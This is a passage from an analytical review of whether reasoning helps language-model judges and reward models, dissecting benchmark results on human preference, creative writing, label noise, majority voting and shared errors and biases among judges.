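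Only the first two comparisons test the same model with and without reasoning. DeepSeek serves both versions of V3.2 from the same weights, and Anthropic's customers can turn thinking on or off in Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5-chat and GPT-5-thinking are different models, and Alibaba trained the two Qwen3-4B models separately from a common base. The drop for GPT-5 may therefore be due more to how OpenAI tuned its chat model, which has to please the kind of people who vote on chatbots, than to reasoning.

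Reasoning changed scores on the two human-preference benchmarks by between −1.9 and +1.6 points, with an average of +0.3 on HelpSteer3 and −0.2 on PPE. These changes are very small next to the 19 points that reasoning added in mathematics and code for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They are also hard to distinguish from noise, since a score of 77% on a set of 2,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

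Both mode switches raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 by about 1.5 points, which could be a real effect. But HelpSteer3 includes code and science questions as well as general requests, and Lai and colleagues report only the total. Think-RM's gain on the same benchmark came from code, and it did not improve on general requests. Nearly half of RewardBench 2 tests factual accuracy, mathematics or the ability to follow exact instructions, and the average gain from thinking there was somewhat larger, at 1.2 points.

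Thinking changed the judges' written reasons considerably more than their verdicts, mostly for the better.

### Could noisy labels be hiding a gain?

A defender of reasoning judges could reply that these benchmarks are too noisy to show an improvement. There is some reason to doubt PPE. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.7% on it, seven points below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and also below Qwen3-14B, a small open model, though it beat both on RewardBench 2. Gemini 3 Pro may really be worse at predicting what visitors to a chatbot site will like, but then the PPE score doesn't measure general quality of judgment.

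A simple calculation shows how much noise could hide. Suppose that for every pair there is one response that most people would prefer, and that any individual label records this majority preference with probability p. If a judge picks the majority's choice on a share q of the pairs, its expected label accuracy is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

In the second form, noise multiplies any real improvement in q by 2p − 1. Two labelers agree if both side with the majority or both side against it. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 73% of the time, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73 and p is about 0.84. A perfect judge would score 84%, and a real gain of ten points would appear as 6.8. If p were 0.75, as it might be for a source as mixed as PPE, the same gain would appear as five points.

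This kind of noise shrinks measured gains but doesn't eliminate them. A real improvement of 19 points would still show up as a gain of 9 to 13 points, and there is no gain close to that size in the human-preference results. But a real improvement of two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

The calculation assumes, though, that every pair is equally noisy. Real benchmarks include pairs that nearly everyone judges the same way, which judges already get right with or without reasoning, and pairs on which people split evenly, where no judge can do better than chance. Reasoning can only change the score on the pairs in between, which may be few. A judge could therefore become noticeably better at close but decidable comparisons while its overall score barely changed.

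### Taking the disagreement out of the labels

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids human disagreement by labelling responses without people. It compares scalar and generative reward models on several kinds of long response. For chat, writing and two kinds of question answering, GPT-4o wrote criteria for each request and scored the responses against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that the chosen response was better than each of three others. The reward model being tested had to pick the chosen response out of the four. For mathematics, the labels came from checking the answers, and the reward model compared two responses.

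The best scalar model beat the best generative one on writing (83.1% against 79.4%) and narrowly on chat (81.2% against 80.5%). But the best generative model led in mathematics (90.2% against 78.7%), which Huang and colleagues attribute to chain-of-thought reasoning.

This agrees with the confinement claim but adds only modest support. The models differ in size, training and developer, and the lead in mathematics comes from one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other leading generative models scored between 70% and 80%, about the same as the better scalar models. The labels are also doubtful. Two language models produced them, which avoids human disagreement but introduces a different kind of uncertainty. GPT-4o did the original scoring, yet it agreed with the writing labels only 57% of the time when it later chose directly among the four responses.

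In the same paper, Huang and colleagues inserted factual errors or harmful sentences into responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and tested whether two judges preferred the clean version. GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the responses grew longer, and it did worst when the error was in the middle. A scalar model's accuracy was steadier across lengths, but it caught errors best near the end. A judge may therefore miss an error in a long response even when it is able to check the fact.

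*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgments but filters out much of the disagreement. Nine doctoral students compared responses to questions about images, judging one criterion at a time. Three of them judged each case, and the researchers kept a judgment only if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third called it a tie. The open-ended part covers image descriptions and everyday questions about pictures. The reasoning part covers mathematics, science and puzzles. In each of its pairs, the final answers are either both right or both wrong, so a judge can't pick the better response by solving the problem and has to assess the quality of the reasoning.

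The benchmark does not test the same model with and without reasoning, so the closest comparison is between OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers directly, and three later OpenAI models that reason first. The table gives accuracy in percent and shows two of the five open-ended criteria separately.

| Judge | Open-ended, average | Open-ended, factual accuracy | Open-ended, creativity and expressiveness | Reasoning part, average |
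|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6 | 65.8 | 76.2 | 69.8 |
| o4-mini | 69.7 | 65.8 | 69.4 | 80.9 |
| o3 | 69.2 | 72.9 | 63.2 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5 | 68.5 | 75.7 | 58.6 | 77.4 |

The three reasoning models lead GPT-4o by 8 to 11 points on the reasoning part but have no lead on the open-ended part, even though its labels are much cleaner than PPE's. GPT-4o was at a slight disadvantage throughout, because the researchers discarded pairs as easy when three models, including GPT-4o, gave unanimous verdicts. This may exaggerate GPT-4o's deficit on the reasoning part, but it makes its draw on the open-ended part more impressive.

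The two parts still differ in some ways even with cleaner labels. Before filtering, annotators agreed less on open-ended responses than on reasoning (chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 against 0.81). Across the criteria, the best commercial judges also tended to do better where people agreed more. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from the questions rather than the judges. That would explain why all judges score lower on open-ended tasks, but not why GPT-4o catches up there.

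A better explanation is that the open-ended average combines a gain on one criterion with a loss on another, and the two nearly cancel out. GPT-5 is 10 points more accurate than GPT-4o at deciding which response has fewer factual errors, but 18 points less accurate at deciding which is more creative and expressive. o3 is 7 points more accurate than GPT-4o on the first criterion and 13 points less accurate on the second. With about 190 judgments on each criterion, an 18-point gap is unlikely to be chance, though OpenAI changed much else between these models besides the reasoning.

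On this evidence, the gains extend beyond tasks with answer keys to open-ended tasks, but mainly to the parts that a careful reader could check, such as whether a description matches the picture or a reply answers the question. A judge that reasons before comparing two pieces of career advice might well catch a misstated visa rule, but the available results give little reason to expect reasoning to make it much better at recognising which advice suits the person. Every model in these comparisons dates from 2025 or earlier, so later models trained to reason about matters of taste might do better.

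Training on more mathematics seems unlikely to be enough. Xiong and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model, using reinforcement learning on visual reasoning problems. The training had made them better at solving problems, but as judges they became less likely to recognize when a response was better on one criterion and worse on another, and more often preferred the same response on both. A judge that rewards stories or difficult letters has to recognize these trade-offs, because the more vivid version is often less accurate or less tactful.

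## Can a judge of creative writing gain from reasoning?

Creative writing is the hardest test for reasoning judges, because very little of what makes one story better than another can be looked up or worked out. Results on two benchmarks from 2025 seem to conflict. Judges that reason before judging appear to beat scalar reward models by 29 points on one, but a judge tested on the other became less accurate when its developers trained it to give reasons.

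### The 81.8% figure

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), by Ying, Li and colleagues, introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses first released in October 2025. It covers 51 kinds of writing, from poems and scripts to eulogies and product reviews. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and publishable, 2 competent but predictable, and 1 formulaic. A pair qualified only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the two scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different. The aim was to leave pairs that a judge could not decide by spotting a mistake.

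The table shows label accuracy in percent for the paper's seven reward models. The three reasoning judges are all from the RM-R1 family.

| Reward model | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 56.8 | 50.3 |
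| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | reasoning | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | reasoning | 81.8 | 73.3 |

In their abstract, Ying and colleagues report 52.7% for scalar models and 81.8% for reasoning judges, and conclude that judging taste may require intermediate reasoning. But 52.7% is an average over four models and two languages, while 81.8% is the best score of one model in one language. Averaged the same way, the reasoning judges score about 64.5%, a lead of 12 points rather than 29. One of them scored 50.3% in Chinese, no better than guessing.

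The 81.8% may also be wrong. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a separate test of two of the RM-R1 judges, with genre scores that fit the English set. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B scored 57.4%, close to its original 56.8%, but RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.8%, 22 points below its original 81.8%. A difference in procedure could explain this only if it greatly affected one judge and barely affected the other.

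Another oddity in the original scores is RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's 85.9% in English scriptwriting. That category appears to have 23 pairs, because the other six reward models' scores all match a whole number of correct answers out of 23 (12 correct, for example, makes 52.2%). No whole number of correct answers out of 23 gives 85.9%, although an average over several runs could. If 59.8% is the right overall figure, the three reasoning judges average 59.7% in English, and none of them beats RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model.

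The scalar results have problems too. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in all eight genres, although the models come from different developers, differ in size, and have different Chinese scores. This is almost certainly a copying error, so at least one of the two 46.8% figures is probably wrong. AceMath is also a reward model for mathematics, so its poor performance on creative writing is weak evidence about scalar models in general.

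The pairs are not really matched for length, although the paper claims they are. The preferred English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer (962 and 792), so much of the gap comes from some very long preferred responses, but a judge that favors longer responses would still have had an advantage.

Even if every number were right, the comparison couldn't show that reasoning made the difference, because the judges also differ in starting model and training data. The same is true of RM-R1's own comparison with a scalar model. Ying and colleagues also didn't test any judge with its reasoning removed.

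They also tested 14 general-purpose language models as judges and found almost no relation between reasoning ability and accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). In English, Doubao-1.5-Pro, which they class as a non-reasoning model, was the most accurate at 68.7%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. This finding can temper the main result, but it is weak evidence on its own. With only 14 models, a correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.6, and the models differ in many ways besides reasoning.

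### The same judge with reasoning switched off

In June 2026, Chen, Dong and colleagues published the missing test in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. They ran Qwen3-32B on 263 of the WritingPreferenceBench pairs with its thinking mode off and then on, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Thinking raised accuracy from 61.6% to 63.9% without a written rubric, and from 60.7% to 63.7% with one.

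A gain of two or three points on 263 pairs could easily be chance. The details are less encouraging still, because the share of pairs on which the judge changed its mind when the responses swapped places rose from 16.0% to 21.3%. From these figures and the accuracies without a rubric, one can work out what happened to the pairs:

| Qwen3-32B's verdicts on 263 pairs | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
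| Right in both orders | 141 | 140 |
| Right in one order only | 42 | 56 |
| Wrong in both orders | 80 | 67 |

Thinking did not increase the number of pairs that the judge reliably got right. The whole gain came from pairs that it had consistently gotten wrong and now judged differently depending on the order of the two texts. This seems to reflect greater uncertainty more than better judgment. It is still something of an improvement, because inconsistent verdicts do less harm in training than consistently wrong ones, at least if developers average over both orders.

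Without a rubric, three newer models scored lower on these pairs than Qwen3-32B did in either mode. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, Kimi-K2.6 55.9% and GLM-5.1 59.1%.

### A judge that got worse when it gave reasons

The second benchmark, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, July 2025), uses stories by people from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where users post short stories in response to a prompt and other users upvote the ones they like. In each pair, the preferred story is the one with more upvotes.

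Upvotes are a crude measure, so Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. They also kept a pair only if the winner was posted after the loser, so that it had less time to collect votes. Winners were longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until the winner was shorter as often as it was longer. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 or later.

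The precautions made a difference. A small scalar model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at about 65% on the test set. With the timing rule but no length balancing, it reached about 70% and usually scored the longer story higher.

Fein and colleagues then trained three kinds of judge on the filtered pairs: a scalar model, a generative judge that wrote only "A" or "B", and a judge that wrote a rationale before its verdict, in imitation of rationales by GPT-4.1. The first two scored about 78%. The third scored 72%, rising to 74% at larger sizes. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%.

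This comparison is much better than the one between RM-R1 and the scalar models, because the second and third judges were trained on the same story pairs and started from the same kinds of model. The six-point drop is also far too large to be noise on 2,480 pairs, even though *EnGRICH* (2026) mentions that the test set repeats some comparisons.

Fein and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning adds textual noise when a judge assesses a narrative. The way they trained the judge points to a narrower explanation. GPT-4.1 agreed with the upvotes only 70% of the time when it judged the stories itself, so the smaller judge was learning to discuss stories like a model that often disagreed with these readers. Imitation training also applies to every token, so if a rationale has 200 tokens and the verdict has one, nearly all of the training goes toward sounding like GPT-4.1 and very little toward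 choosing the right story. The judge that writes only "A" or "B" is trained only on the choice, and can use patterns that neither it nor GPT-4.1 would put into words.

Some of those patterns would be hard to name. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs closely and found that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, such as a tyrant queen who defeats her opponents with absurd politeness. The losing stories often felt dry or had too many characters, but errors of grammar and coherence did not generally distinguish them from the winners. A judge can easily list "humor" as a criterion, but it still has to assess whether a particular joke is funny.

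So LitBench shows that imitating another model's reasons can hurt, but it doesn't show that reasoning itself does. Its closest test of that compares two untrained judges from the same developer. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, scored 71.0%, and DeepSeek-V3, which gave only a short explanation, scored 70.0%.

### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

The results conflict less without the doubtful 81.8%. For judges with no special training in fiction, long reasoning added about two points on WritingPreferenceBench and one on LitBench, and neither gain is clearly different from zero. It is still unclear why the RM-R1 judges keep some lead over scalar models on one benchmark while a reasoning judge trails on the other.

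Whether a judge gains from reasoning may depend partly on how it learned to reason. LitBench's judge learned only by imitation, whereas the RM-R1 judges also went through reinforcement learning. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence for this in *Rewarding Creativity*. They had professional screenwriters compare story continuations, and trained judges in two stages. The judges first learned to imitate about 1,400 judgments by Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they matched the screenwriters' preference whichever continuation was shown first. They then went through reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on other pairs where several language models had agreed.

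On 500 test pairs labeled by screenwriters, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 58.2% after imitation and 64.5% after reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter judge rose from 63.1% to 68.3%, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. This fits the idea that imitation is the weak point. But reinforcement learning also used many more pairs, and Li and colleagues did not train a judge that wrote no reasons, which might have gained just as much from the extra training.

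Their scalar models scored only 51.8% to 54.1%, but LitBench's scalar model reached 78%, so the low scores are weaker support for reasoning than they would otherwise be. The gap may come from the amount of training data. A scalar model has to learn its scoring layer from scratch, and a few thousand screenwriters' choices may not be enough, while a generative judge can use what it has already learned about stories. The labels may also have contributed. The paper's main text describes preferences from screenwriters supplemented by agreement among models, but an appendix attributes the preference data to models such as Gemini and Claude, so the scalar models may have learned from labels that did not reflect the screenwriters' taste very well.

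Who labelled the pairs could matter too. WritingPreferenceBench's annotators had eight hours of training and a detailed rubric, with criteria such as avoiding rigid templates and showing events through action and dialogue. A judge that works through similar criteria might reach similar verdicts. Reddit users follow no rubric, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people also upvote for social reasons. If this difference in labelling were the main explanation, though, switching on reasoning should help clearly more on the annotated pairs than on the Reddit pairs, and the small gains above give little sign of that.

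A judge's accuracy may also depend on who wrote the stories. WritingPreferenceBench pairs one machine-written text with another, and LitBench pairs one human story with another. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, asked judges to pick the best of four stories and found that existing judges did markedly worse when the preferred story was by a person and the others were by language models. Fein and colleagues tested their scalar model on machine-written stories. The model picked the best and worst of many stories that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had written for the same prompt, and crowd workers then compared the two. The workers chose the model's top pick 57% of the time and its bottom pick 41%, a modest margin for a judge that scores 78% on human stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. A policy's responses are all machine-written, so accuracy on human stories may overstate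 how well a judge would work in training.

Training on the right kind of comparison seems to matter more than any of these differences. Qwen2.5-7B scored 60% on LitBench before training, and judges trained on LitBench's pairs reached about 78%. Xia and colleagues trained a scalar version of Qwen3-8B on roughly 100,000 pairs of stories. It picked the preferred story 75.0% of the time, against 53.5% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B acting as a judge, 56.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66.3% for GPT-4o. Their initial labels came from votes by four language models. People checked the results and ranked the stories themselves where the models strongly disagreed, but some of the gain may still be agreement with those models. Even so, the gains of around 20 points from relevant training are much larger than any from switching on reasoning.

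That helps explain the scalar models' scores on WritingPreferenceBench. None of those models had been trained specifically for creative writing, and one had been built for mathematics. Their 52.7% average may mostly measure how badly general preferences transfer to fiction.

### Reasoning about the request instead of the stories

*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) takes a middle approach. One model writes criteria for each prompt, and a judge then uses them to compare two responses. The criteria for a wedding blessing included emotional resonance, brevity and cultural appropriateness, while those for a scary story might prioritize atmosphere and a plot twist. Training rewards the judge only for reaching the correct verdict given the criteria, which avoids spending most of the training on imitating a critic's prose.

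Trained partly on LitBench, the 8-billion-parameter version reached 80.7% on the test set, against about 78% for the best judges in the original paper. (One caption describes this as agreement with commercial models, but the baseline scores are identical to LitBench's figures for agreement with upvotes.)

Wei and colleagues credit the criteria for much of this result. But they did not train the same judge without criteria, and they started from a stronger model. Qwen3-8B scored 68.8% on LitBench before any training, nine points more than Qwen2.5-7B in the original study. The starting model can matter a great deal. When Xia and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the same story pairs, Llama scored 61.4% and Qwen scored 75.0%. A lead of under three points could therefore come entirely from the newer model.

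In Chen, Dong and colleagues' test, rubrics did not improve accuracy on creative writing for most judges. GPT-5.2 was the exception, with accuracy rising from 52.7% to 57.2%. Rubrics still seem promising, because deciding what a wedding blessing should do is closer to the kind of problem that reasoning can solve than deciding which of two blessings is more moving. But criteria may help only if the judge has also learned how these readers apply them.

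### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to vary the ingredients one at a time. They could collect several thousand pairs of stories written to the same prompts, some by people and some by language models, and have both ordinary readers and professional writers choose the better story in every pair. They would then train four judges from the same starting model on the same pairs:

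- one that imitates the correct verdict and writes nothing else
- one that imitates a stronger model's reasons and then gives the verdict
- one that learns by reinforcement learning to give only a verdict
- one that learns by reinforcement learning to reason first

Comparing the last two would isolate the effect of reasoning, because both would get the same reward on the same pairs. Comparing the second and fourth would show how much depends on the way a judge learns to reason, if both saw the same amount of data. The researchers would train each judge once on the readers' choices and once on the writers', then test all eight on human-written pairs and machine-written pairs separately.

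If imitation caused LitBench's drop, the second judge should do worst under both sets of labels. If the labels matter most, reasoning should help the judges predict the writers' choices but not the readers', even on the same pairs of stories. A gain only on machine-written pairs would suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on authorship. If relevant training data is nearly all that matters, the four judges should score about the same. Existing results suggest this last outcome is the most likely, perhaps with the imitating judge a few points behind.

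The test set would have to be larger than most. If two judges disagree on 20% of pairs, reliably detecting a three-point difference between them (with an 80% chance at the 5% significance level) would take about 1,700 pairs for each kind of story and label. The 500 pairs that Li and colleagues' screenwriters labeled would be enough to reliably detect only a difference of nearly six points or more.

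## Which errors can more thinking remove, and which does it leave?

Suppose a user asks for a condolence note to a colleague, under 150 words, that mentions her late father's garden. A judge compares two drafts and picks the one labeled worse. It may have missed that this draft is 190 words long, or that it never mentions the garden. Perhaps the choice was close, and the judge would have picked the other draft on another run. The judge may also favor polished notes whatever the occasion. Or people may disagree about which draft is kinder, because only one mentions heaven, and the label records only one person's view.

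A wrong verdict can come from a missed checkable detail, random variation between runs, systematic bias or disagreement among people. Label accuracy counts these errors the same way, but they respond very differently to more thinking. Turning on reasoning may have helped judges of fiction so little because few of their errors were the kind that thinking removes.

### Details that a judge can check

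*Reasoning Is Not Free* sorts its cases into three patterns. Reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something, is redundant when the better response is obvious, and hurts when it brings in irrelevant considerations. The paper's example of verification is the question about factors of 7, where the judge caught a mistake by working out the answer itself. Its example of redundancy is a pair of short answers about the color of Mars, one naming iron oxide as the cause and the other copper oxide. The judge chose iron oxide both with and without reasoning.

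Thinking helps a judge catch details that it would miss at a glance but can find by working through steps. The word limit and the garden are examples, since a judge that lists what the user asked for and checks each draft against the list will probably notice what is missing. The copper oxide error can also be checked, but the judge already knew the answer.

In the example of harm, the medical question about the tuning fork, the reasoning judge complained that one response focused on the dominant arm and didn't explain why 128 Hz was better than 256 Hz. These complaints may be irrelevant, but the judge had also settled on the wrong option, so it is hard to tell which mistake led to its wrong verdict. Open-ended tasks probably leave more room for irrelevant considerations. For example, a judge that thinks long enough about a condolence note might mark it down for not offering help with the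 funeral. The paper's few selected examples don't show how often each pattern occurs.

Judges can also miss checkable details because they have too many to check. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether a response broke a rule, once with the rule alone and once with the rule inside a longer set. In one case, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The response calls it generally safe, suggests trying it for a few weeks and doesn't recommend seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule about regulated advice, but found none when given OpenAI's whole Model Spec, which contains that rule.

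*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested six judges, including the reasoning models Olmo-3-32B-Think and GPT-OSS-120B. When a judge's verdicts on shorter and longer sets of rules conflicted, it was almost always more lenient with the longer set, and such conflicts became more common as the set grew. The prompt for the full set required a verdict on every rule before the overall one, so the judge could not skip a rule. Liao and colleagues found that prompts for structured reasoning did not reliably improve consistency, while further training and clearer rules did.

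An inconsistency shows that one of the two verdicts is wrong, but not which one. Some of the single-rule verdicts may have been too strict, but in the melatonin case the stricter verdict seems right. If the same thing happens with rubrics for writing, ten short checks, one per criterion, might catch more problems than a single long deliberation about all ten.

### Variation from run to run

Developers usually run reasoning judges with some randomness, so the same judge can reach different verdicts on the same pair. The obvious remedy is to run it several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, so that failing on a pair once makes it no more likely to fail on that pair again. A majority of five is right if at least three of the votes are, which has a probability of

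10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.84

With 25 votes, accuracy would reach about 98%.

Now suppose the judge fails on the same 20% of pairs in every run. To be right 70% of the time overall, it must be right 87.5% of the time on the other pairs. Five votes get 98.4% of those pairs right, so total accuracy is 0.8 × 0.984, or about 79%. More votes bring it closer to 80% but can never raise it above that. A benchmark that runs each judge once would give both judges the same score.

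Voting can lower accuracy on a pair, because it favors whatever verdict the judge usually reaches. If the judge gets a pair right in only 40% of runs, the majority verdict from five independent runs is right only 32% of the time.

DeepSeek-GRM's results look much more like the case with repeated failures. Thirty-two votes raised its average accuracy by only about one point. If its errors had been independent, accuracy would have reached about 99%. Most of the errors must therefore have recurred from run to run, even with new principles each time.

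A long chain of reasoning can work a little like voting if the judge reconsiders its first impression several times. But each reconsideration depends on the text before it, so the reconsiderations are probably less independent than votes from separate runs.

Reasoning can also hide a judge's uncertainty. Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score, and developers can use the probability-weighted average instead of the most likely score. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared these probabilities with and without a brief explanation before the score. When GPT-4o scored single responses on RewardBench, the explanation cut the standard deviation of its score distribution from about 10% of the scale to 4%. They suggest that the judge commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty.

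That uncertainty contained useful information. Without explanations, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, but the average scores on those pairs still favored the better response 72% of the time. When Wang and colleagues used average scores, judges were more accurate without explanations in 30 of 40 comparisons. Explanations also reduced accuracy on mathematics and code, where Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 81.9% to 70.2%. When the judges picked a winner instead of giving scores, explanations mostly helped, though not for GPT-4o on RewardBench.

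These were older models writing brief explanations, so their accuracy is weak evidence about judges that developers have trained to reason at length. But if the narrowing also occurs in those judges, it could weaken the training signal. A judge's expected score can be 7.4 only if both 7 and 8 are still likely when it writes the score. If the reasoning has already made 7 nearly certain, two responses of slightly different quality will tie, and the policy will learn nothing from the difference. Developers can recover some of the spread by averaging scores from several runs, each with its own reasoning, but every run takes more compute.

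### Mistakes that different judges share

The same arithmetic applies when the votes come from different models. Developers often use panels of judges in the hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. To test this, researchers record whether each judge was right or wrong on each item, then calculate how strongly the judges' errors correlate. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry roughly as much information as

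n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In the example with repeated failures, the correlation between runs is 0.58. Five runs are therefore worth 1.5 independent votes, and no number of runs is worth more than 1.7.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured these correlations on pairs of responses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a simpler task, in which judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer is the majority view of 100 people. The first four rows of the table show the main results from Hossain and colleagues, and the last row shows Kohli's.

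| Panel | Test | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | RewardBench 2 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | RewardBench 2 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five open ones | RewardBench 2 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
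| Nine models from seven developers | Sentence pairs | 68% | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |

The most accurate judges shared the most errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each wrong on about 8% of the RewardBench 2 pairs. If their errors were independent, any two would both be wrong on about 0.6% of pairs, but the actual rate was 7.7 times as high, or about 5%. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more independent but didn't make the panel more accurate, because the weaker models were wrong so often.

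The 0.56 correlation probably overstates how many blind spots these three judges share. If a pair's label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly will be marked wrong. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge independently makes real errors on 4% of pairs. Their measured errors would then correlate at 0.46 even though they share no blind spots. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing labels barely affected the correlation, but they report this for the small open models, which make so many errors that a few bad labels hardly matter. Wrong labels are a real possibility because RewardBench 2 takes some of its labels from language models, as Kohli points out.

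The judges still share errors when scored against Kohli's own labels, which are better. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. With the same individual accuracy but independent errors, a majority vote would have reached about 94%. The actual majority vote reached 72.0%, barely better than the best single judge's 71.8%. Human readers disagreed on many of the items, but even where at least 80% of them agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

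Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46, which left the nine judges with 1.9 effective votes. The panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Removing each judge's random slips could also have raised the correlation, because the remaining errors would be mostly shared, but it should have made the panel more accurate. Kohli concludes that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one prompt and a task with three possible answers, which is very different from an open-ended task such as comparing condolence notes.

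Reinforcement learning alone does not seem to make judges err on the same items. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small open models as judges with GRPO, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The experiment does not explain why frontier judges share errors so much more often.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, show how shared mistakes can distort a judge's verdicts. They compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure of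 similarity.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated stronger models because it rejected correct answers that it had missed. A judge that follows the RM-R1 instructions and solves a problem before comparing the responses runs the same risk. If its own solution is wrong, careful comparison will lead it to the response with the same mistake.

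### Preferences for position, length and family

All nine of Kohli's judges tended to favor the response labeled A on RewardBench, although the prompt told them not to let the order influence them. Developers can largely cancel a steady preference like this by showing the judge each pair in both orders, without having it think longer.

Reasoning seems to reduce position bias mainly when it gives the judge a better basis for its verdict. In the earlier tests of Qwen3 judges, thinking made verdicts more consistent across the two answer orders in mathematics and code, but not in ordinary chat or creative writing. Those results also include random variation, since a judge that guesses at random will often contradict itself without preferring either position.

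The same probably applies to length. The prompt in *Reasoning Is Not Free* told both judges to ignore length, but on the question about factors of 7, only the judge that calculated the answer wasn't swayed by the more detailed response. With two condolence notes there is nothing to calculate, and a judge that favors longer notes can easily describe the extra length as thoughtfulness. The 2024 survey *From Generation to Judgment* reports that longer reasoning has significantly improved judges' accuracy and fairness. That may well be true on average, but the average could hide the difference between these two kinds of task.

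Self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favor its own writing, does not seem to disappear as models improve. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased toward their own work and were sometimes more biased.

In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, Garg (2026) had models trained to have different characters judge the same stories. More reassuringly, the judges favored stories from their own character or model family only slightly. But a judge's character did affect its scores, so a developer who picks a judge for creative writing is also picking its taste in stories, even if the judge shows little favoritism.

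Even when favoritism is weak, judges from different families can make similar errors. In Kohli's panel, the pair with the most correlated errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), which come from different companies. The average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same company, only slightly above the 0.39 for pairs from different companies. Using another company's model as the judge should help with self-preference, but it does little to prevent shared mistakes.

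### Disagreement among people

If people divide evenly over which of two condolence notes is better, more thinking won't help a judge determine the right answer. At most, the judge can predict that people will disagree.

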